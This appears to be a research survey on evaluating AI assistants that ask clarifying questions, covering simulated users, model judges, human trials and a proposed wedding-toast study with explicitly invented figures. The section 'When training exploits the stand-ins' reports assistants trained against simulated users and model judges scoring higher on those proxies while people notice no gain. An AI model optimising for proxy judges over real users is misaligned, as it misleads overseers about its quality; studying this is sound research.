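Dou and colleagues' ratings suggest that people often want different things. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated their final documents differently 74% of the time, and by more than one point 42.5% of the time. Some probably had better conversations or were more generous raters, but taste must account for part of the difference. The model judge's ratings of documents had a correlation of 0.83 with people's, but that was for group averages, in which individual differences largely cancel out.

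A general standard fails on length, for example, because people want different lengths for different pieces of writing. In the writing trial by Suh and colleagues, one participant preferred a response because it was "a slightly longer letter which is what i was aiming for". Another liked responses that were "straight to the point, which is better for a short blog post". A judge that always prefers longer text would agree with only the first participant.

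A model judge may be too lenient even when researchers give it a statement of what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's verdicts with people's on 89 answers to ambiguous queries. The two agreed on 72. People were satisfied with 74 of the answers, so a simulated user that accepted everything would have agreed with them slightly more often. Of the 15 answers that people rejected, the simulated user accepted 7. These were factual queries, where the user's meaning was definite enough to write down.

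A judge's ratings also miss how it felt to take part in the conversation. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they rated the response itself hardly any higher (5.6 against 5.4, a difference that could be due to chance). Reading the whole conversation may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how human-like the customer service agent was, its average rating was more than half the length of the scale above that of the people who had talked to the agent. Automatic checks of the outcome also disagreed with people, who judged 70.6% of the tasks that failed the check to be successful and a third of the tasks that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

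### When training exploits the stand-ins

Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulated user by training copies of one small assistant with the same judges and changing only the model that played the user. That model was either told to role-play or fine-tuned on real users' messages. Besides the trial with people, they tested the assistants on WildBench, which has an assistant write the next response in real conversations. WildBench used different judges from those used in training.

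| Test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Wins against untrained, WildBench | – | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Wins against untrained, people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that user and 12 with the fine-tuned one, but people noticed no improvement. The judges were the same in both tests, so the drop from 20 to 12 comes from the change of simulated user. The remaining 12 points may partly reflect the judges' preferences, because the same models supplied the reward in training. The small advantage on WildBench, which used different judges, is consistent with that explanation, but the tasks were also different.

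The choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of WildBench's requirements than the one trained with the role-playing user. There was no significant difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mainly on problem-solving ability, while open-ended tasks depend on following what the user wants over several turns.

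Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Giving it a real opening message raised the win rate on WildBench from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personas to the role-play instructions gave 61.3%. A larger fine-tuned user model raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%, but a larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, which suggests that more fluent role-play is not necessarily more lifelike.

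### Whether it is enough to rank questions correctly

One can reply that a simulated user only has to rank questions by usefulness as people would, not resemble people in every respect. Saying "thank you" after every answer makes it less realistic but no worse at telling useful questions from useless ones.

Research on search engines supports this. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no relation between how human a classifier rated a simulator and how well the simulator ranked search systems (a correlation of 0.09). *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulator's ranking of 14 conversational search systems with the official one from NIST, the US standards institute. The correlation was 0.65, so about 82% of pairs of systems were in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's. These close cases matter because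 preference training often involves choosing between two similar questions.

Some unrealistic habits of simulated users change which assistant ranks higher. Suppose one assistant asks three questions that recover 60% of what the user wants. Another asks ten questions that recover 90%, but its first three recover only 30%. The second assistant does better with a simulated user that answers every question, but the first does better with a person who stops after three. In M R and colleagues' trial, the median participant answered three questions.

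The defence would be convincing if:

- people and simulated users ranked the same questions about the same request in the same order, including questions of similar quality
- the order stayed the same when a different model played the user or judged the result
- improvements in simulation predicted improvements with people.

Suh and colleagues' role-playing user fails the last test. It rated the two trained assistants equally and both far above the untrained one, whereas people preferred one trained assistant and found the other no better than the untrained one. The fine-tuned user at least ranked the assistant people preferred first. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that several models may agree only because they share an error.

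M R and colleagues' results are the best support for the defence. The researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, whereas their simulated users' patience didn't depend on what the assistant had already learned. The benefits of training still carried over to real people. The table lists their trial with the others in which people used trained assistants.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Outcome |
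|---|---|---|---|
| M R and colleagues | 76 | Getting an image that matches a photograph | Closer match than with the untrained model, after fewer questions |
| Wu and colleagues | 201 | Blog post, creative writing or personal statement | 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, against 42.6% for the untrained model |
| Suh and colleagues | 283 | Blog post, creative writing or personal statement | Won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model after training with a role-playing user, 58.1% with a fine-tuned one |
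| Kim and colleagues | 75 | Story, poem or personal essay | No clear difference in ratings from the untrained model |

The success in the first row came on a task where every participant had a definite target. In the writing trials, people had to decide for themselves what was good, and the results range from no detectable difference to a moderate preference. Only Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user. None of the four trials varied the judge used in training, so it is still unknown how much users lose when an assistant learns a judge's taste instead of theirs.

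## How to evaluate questions about creative requests

A wedding toast has no correct version, but the person giving it can say which of two drafts they prefer. An evaluation can use that preference to compare a draft the model writes without asking questions with one the same model writes after the user answers its questions. If users prefer the second draft, the questions were worth asking. Researchers have already tried most parts of this test, usually for other purposes.

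The judge should be the person who made the request. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025), crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated some of the same conversations as if they had been the user. Their average rating correlated only weakly with the user's own, at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for factual topics. The comparison used chats rather than creative requests, and only about 50 of each kind, but taste in creative writing such as toasts is probably at least as personal.

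### Three drafts of one toast

Suppose 100 people who really do have a toast to give take part, each with their own request. The test has five steps:

1. The user types the request. The model writes a direct draft at once, but the user doesn't see it yet.
2. The model asks its questions, and the user answers or skips them.
3. The model writes an own-answers draft from the request and this conversation.
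4. The model writes a swapped-answers draft from the same request and another user's conversation, much as STaR-GATE's control swapped personas.
5. The user reads all three drafts, unlabelled and in random order, and ranks them by which they would rather give.

All three drafts leave gaps for names and personal stories, because otherwise the swapped-answers draft might describe how someone else's sister drove into a pond, and the user would know at once that it wasn't meant for them. With the stories left out, the test can't measure the benefit of a question that draws out a good one. To test such questions, researchers can fill the gaps and compare only the own-answers and direct drafts.

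Each pair of drafts isolates something different:

- **Own answers against direct:** the whole benefit of asking.
- **Own answers against swapped answers:** the benefit of this user's particular answers. Both drafts follow a conversation, so extra length or effort should affect them about equally.
- **Swapped answers against direct:** what any conversation adds, such as a longer or more specific draft, minus the harm done by following the wrong person's wishes.

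When a test replaces a user's answers with another user's, the result depends heavily on who the other user is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that used a person's past news articles to predict the category of a new one. Replacing these articles with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but a random person usually writes about different topics. When the replacements matched the originals in category and were similar in content, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping answers between a toast for a sister and one for a retiring boss would exaggerate the benefit of asking in the same way, so the other user should have a similar request.

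The two users' answers should differ, though. If both asked for something short and funny, their drafts would be nearly the same and the benefit would disappear. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, avoid this problem when they choose which records of a user's past behaviour to show a model. They compare each record with other people's records, matched on things such as subject and length but not on what the person did.

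The own-answers draft should have to beat the direct draft as well as the swapped-answers draft. Someone who wants a short, dry toast may prefer their own-answers draft to a long, sentimental swapped-answers draft and still like the direct draft best. Liu and colleagues apply the same rule to user records, counting a record as personally useful only if the user's records as a whole also improve on using none.

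A model trained to ask questions may have become worse at writing without them, so comparing against its own direct draft could overstate the benefit of asking. Romanova and colleagues found a similar effect with personal histories. A person's history seemed to add 4.8 points when they hid it from a model trained to use it, but only 2.3 when they compared against a model trained to work without one. Researchers can check for this by adding a direct draft written by the model before it was trained to ask questions.

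Users could also be asked separately how well each draft follows what they said, since a toast can follow every answer and still be dull. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares texts written from requirements given all at once or in pieces, and its reviewers judge how well each text follows the constraints separately from its overall quality.

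### What 100 users could show

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the rankings come out like this:

| Comparison | Users who prefer the first draft | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers over direct | 64 of 100 | 55% to 73% |
| Own answers over swapped answers | 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% |
| Swapped answers over direct | 42 of 100 | 32% to 52% |

For a share *p* of *n* users, the interval is approximately

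$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the first row, the square root is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, so the interval extends 9.4 percentage points on either side of 64%. The whole interval is above 50%, so asking helped overall. The second row shows that it mattered whose answers the model used. In the third row, the interval includes 50%, so there is no sign that someone else's answers improve a toast, and they may make it worse.

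If 60 users instead preferred the swapped-answers draft to the direct one, and the own-answers draft did no better than the swapped one, the questions would have helped only by making the model write longer or more careful drafts. The developer could probably get that improvement without questions by changing the model's instructions.

Researchers should record the length of the drafts but not force them to be equally long. If a user answers the model's question by saying to keep the toast to one minute, a shorter draft is part of what the question achieved. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 cases from conversations that users of a Chinese AI assistant had marked as unsatisfactory. The most common problems, wordiness, misread intentions and incomplete work, together accounted for 63.8% of cases, while factual errors accounted for 6.8%.

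Many users may have no preference. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), eight participants blindly compared a model that asks about missing information in maths problems with other models. Against one of them, the asking model won 34.5% of comparisons and lost 21.8%, so about 44% were ties. If 40 of the 100 toast users called a tie and 38 of the other 60 preferred the own-answers draft, its share excluding ties would be 63%, with an interval from 51% to 76%.

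Detecting a small effect takes far more people. Researchers would need around 300 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 58%, which is about what Suh and colleagues found for their better assistant. They would need nearly 800 to have the same chance of detecting a preference of 55%.

### What asking takes from the user

A user can prefer the own-answers draft and still feel that it wasn't worth five minutes of questions. The researchers should therefore record how long each user spends answering. Once the rankings are in, they can reveal which draft came without questions and ask whether the user would rather have had that one at once. Again with invented figures:

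| | Questions were worth it | Would rather have had a draft at once |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred own-answers draft | 50 | 14 |
| Preferred direct draft | 10 | 26 |

Asking questions clearly helped 50 users (interval 40% to 60%), although 64 preferred the draft written after the questions. Ten users liked that draft less but were still glad to have been asked, perhaps because answering helped them think.

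The test also has to count people who give up. Suppose 120 people started, 20 left during the questions, and 64 of the remaining 100 preferred the own-answers draft. That is 64% of those who finished. If the 20 who left are counted as cases where asking failed, the share falls to 53% (64 of 120), and the interval from 44% to 62% no longer excludes the 50% expected by chance.

Evaluators can tell which questions are a nuisance by looking at which ones users skip, but people skip for different reasons. Two buttons, "I don't mind" and "I don't know yet", would separate users with no preference from users who might need to see an example before deciding.

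Clarifying questions can take little effort to answer. In *Is That Clear?*, participants answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation and rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7. Each option came with its advantages and disadvantages, which made choosing easier. An open question such as "What do you want people to feel?" probably takes more thought.

### Criteria, edits and second thoughts

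A ranking doesn't show why users preferred a draft. To find out, evaluators can have users list what the toast should do before the model asks anything, and keep the list from the model. Afterwards, those users mark which of their criteria each draft meets. Only a random half of users should write a list, because writing one may help people make up their minds and so change their answers.

Lists of criteria written in advance are incomplete. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024) had experts write criteria for a model's advice before and after they saw it. Nutrition experts wrote no criteria about whether the advice was easy to understand before seeing it, and an average of 4.2 after. People can also find mistakes in their criteria by using them. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) noticed logical flaws in their criteria when they saw them applied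 to writing samples.

Criteria written after reading the outputs have the opposite weakness. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, lay users and language models all added criteria for features that the outputs happened to contain. Someone who reads a toast ending with a line of poetry may decide that toasts should end that way. Researchers should therefore score the drafts on the criteria written beforehand and use the later additions as clues to what the model could have asked about.

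Editing a draft is closer to what people do in real life than ranking several. If the request is for a toast, for example, researchers can let users revise a draft until they would be willing to read it aloud, then measure how much they changed. To compare kinds of draft fairly, researchers would have to give each kind to a separate group, since few people would bother to revise a draft they had just ranked last.

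But a lack of edits doesn't prove the draft was good. Participants in *Is That Clear?* who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for those who hadn't. They also spent less time reading them (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more that broke a stated requirement (52% against 39%). In one such case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week and had said they would fit it themselves. The assistant recommended a lock they could fit themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

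People were especially lenient when a mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something else. The same leniency could help a draft based on the user's own answers win the ranking. To measure this leniency, researchers can plant a mistake in some drafts, such as making a toast twice as long as the user requested, and count how many users notice.

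Why someone edits a draft is more informative than how much they edit it. In *Is That Clear?*, requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases after the model asked questions, which is the effect useful questions should have. Editing can also be a good sign, because someone who likes a draft may rewrite half of it to make it sound like them.

The ranking also doesn't show whether the options in a question created the wish that the draft then satisfies. A partial check is to show users the same drafts a week later, in a new order and without their answers. If 64 users preferred the own-answers draft on the first day and only 52 do a week later, much of the advantage was temporary. A lasting preference is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the wish existed before the question, because a wish created by the options can also last.

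Researchers could also contact people after the wedding to ask whether they used the draft and how they feel about it. Users care most about this judgment, but it is the hardest to interpret. How they feel depends heavily on how well they spoke, and nobody can know how the guests would have reacted to the other drafts. People whose toast went badly may not reply.

### Variety across users

Questions can only help if people want different things. If nearly everyone wanted a warm three-minute toast, the model could write one without asking. For GATE, Li and colleagues checked whether preferences varied by measuring how much participants disagreed about each test case. The average entropy was 0.77 bits, about what you get when 77% of people give one answer and 23% give the other.

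The drafts should also vary across users. Each user sees only their own draft, so every user might be satisfied even when 60 of the 100 toasts open with the same joke about the groom's cooking. Researchers can detect this repetition by comparing drafts across users, for example with embeddings, and checking whether the own-answers drafts differ from each other more than the direct drafts do.

Variety can't show that the drafts fit the users, though. If the researchers give each user's answers to exactly one other user, the swapped-answers drafts will be about as varied as the own-answers drafts, because both sets use the same 100 sets of answers. A model could also vary its drafts at random. Variety is a useful check for sameness alongside the rankings, but more variety is not always better.

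### Questions without a stated goal

Some conversations don't lead to a draft. Someone might want a model to interview their grandmother about her life, with no plan to use the recording. The value of information is then hard to define, because there is no later decision or response for her answers to improve.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, study open-ended conversations, such as those in oral history, journalism and recruiting. They note that counting the bits of information in an answer doesn't show how useful the question was, since asking a job candidate whether they prefer coffee or tea can yield as many bits as asking whether they would relocate. A fixed list of topics would miss surprises, such as a candidate having worked at NASA.

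De Lima and Yang gave 11 language models the same short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for a given purpose. The models' answers often differed, with most correlations between pairs falling between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. When the purpose was to explore whether "we should oppose collectivism", one small Llama model gave a 97% probability that the argument was worth pursuing, while the Qwen models gave probabilities at or near zero.

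These differences changed the course of simulated interviews. Over 100 steps, one model covered an average of 23 topics and another 45. The models didn't write questions, and the simulated person confirmed each view at random, so the differences came from the models' judgments of what to pursue. Some of the larger models gave much lower priority to points similar to ones the person had already confirmed, but only when their instructions described repetition as less valuable.

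Any score for such questions therefore depends on who is judging. De Lima and Yang treat the interviewing model as the judge, but note that an interviewer may be thinking of what an audience would value. The grandmother may most enjoy talking about her friends, while her family may want to hear how she met her husband and a historian may want to know what she paid for bread. Researchers should choose the judges in advance, have each one compare transcripts from different models, and report each judge's results separately, because an average might favour a model that none of them likes best.

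The speaker asked for the toast and should decide which draft to use, but the sister has to listen to it, so her opinion can also matter. If researchers ask for it, they should report it separately.

### Training rewards and final tests

Few of these measures would work as a training reward, because a reward has to be available for thousands of attempts and remain valid after the model has learned to increase it.

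| Measure | In training | In the final test |
|---|---|---|
| User's blind ranking | Too slow to collect for every attempt, but can help train a model judge | Main result |
| Own answers against swapped answers | Yes, with a model judge, if the own-answers draft also beats the direct one | Yes, judged by the user |
| Criteria written in advance | Yes, as a rubric for that user | Helps explain the ranking |
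| Time and skipped questions | Yes, as a penalty based on real users' behaviour | Yes |
| Edits | Risky, because less checking also raises the score | Yes, with planted mistakes |
| Variety across users | No, because random differences raise it | Check for sameness |
| Judgment days later | No, because it arrives too late | Yes, for users who reply |

A user's criteria make the most practical reward, since a model judge can apply them to any number of drafts. But once every draft meets all the criteria, the model can't learn anything more from them. *RARE* (2026) has a language model compare the attempts and replace the criteria that all of them satisfy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training as new weaknesses appear, including some that penalize tricks such as listing too many details. Both methods keep the reward informative, but a model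 writes the new criteria, so over time they may reflect its preferences more than the user's.

Model judges also tend to overestimate the relevance of personal details. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators considered about 20% of a user's known attributes relevant to a given request, whereas model judges rated 40% to 60% as relevant. A model trained on such a judge could learn to ask the speaker about their job and hobbies and work both into the toast. A judge trained on users' own rankings might make this mistake less often.

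The final test should use people whose rankings and answers played no part in training. Romanova and colleagues found that using a person's own history instead of a similar person's raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for people whose data the model had trained on. For new people, the gain was 0.65 points, with an interval that included zero.
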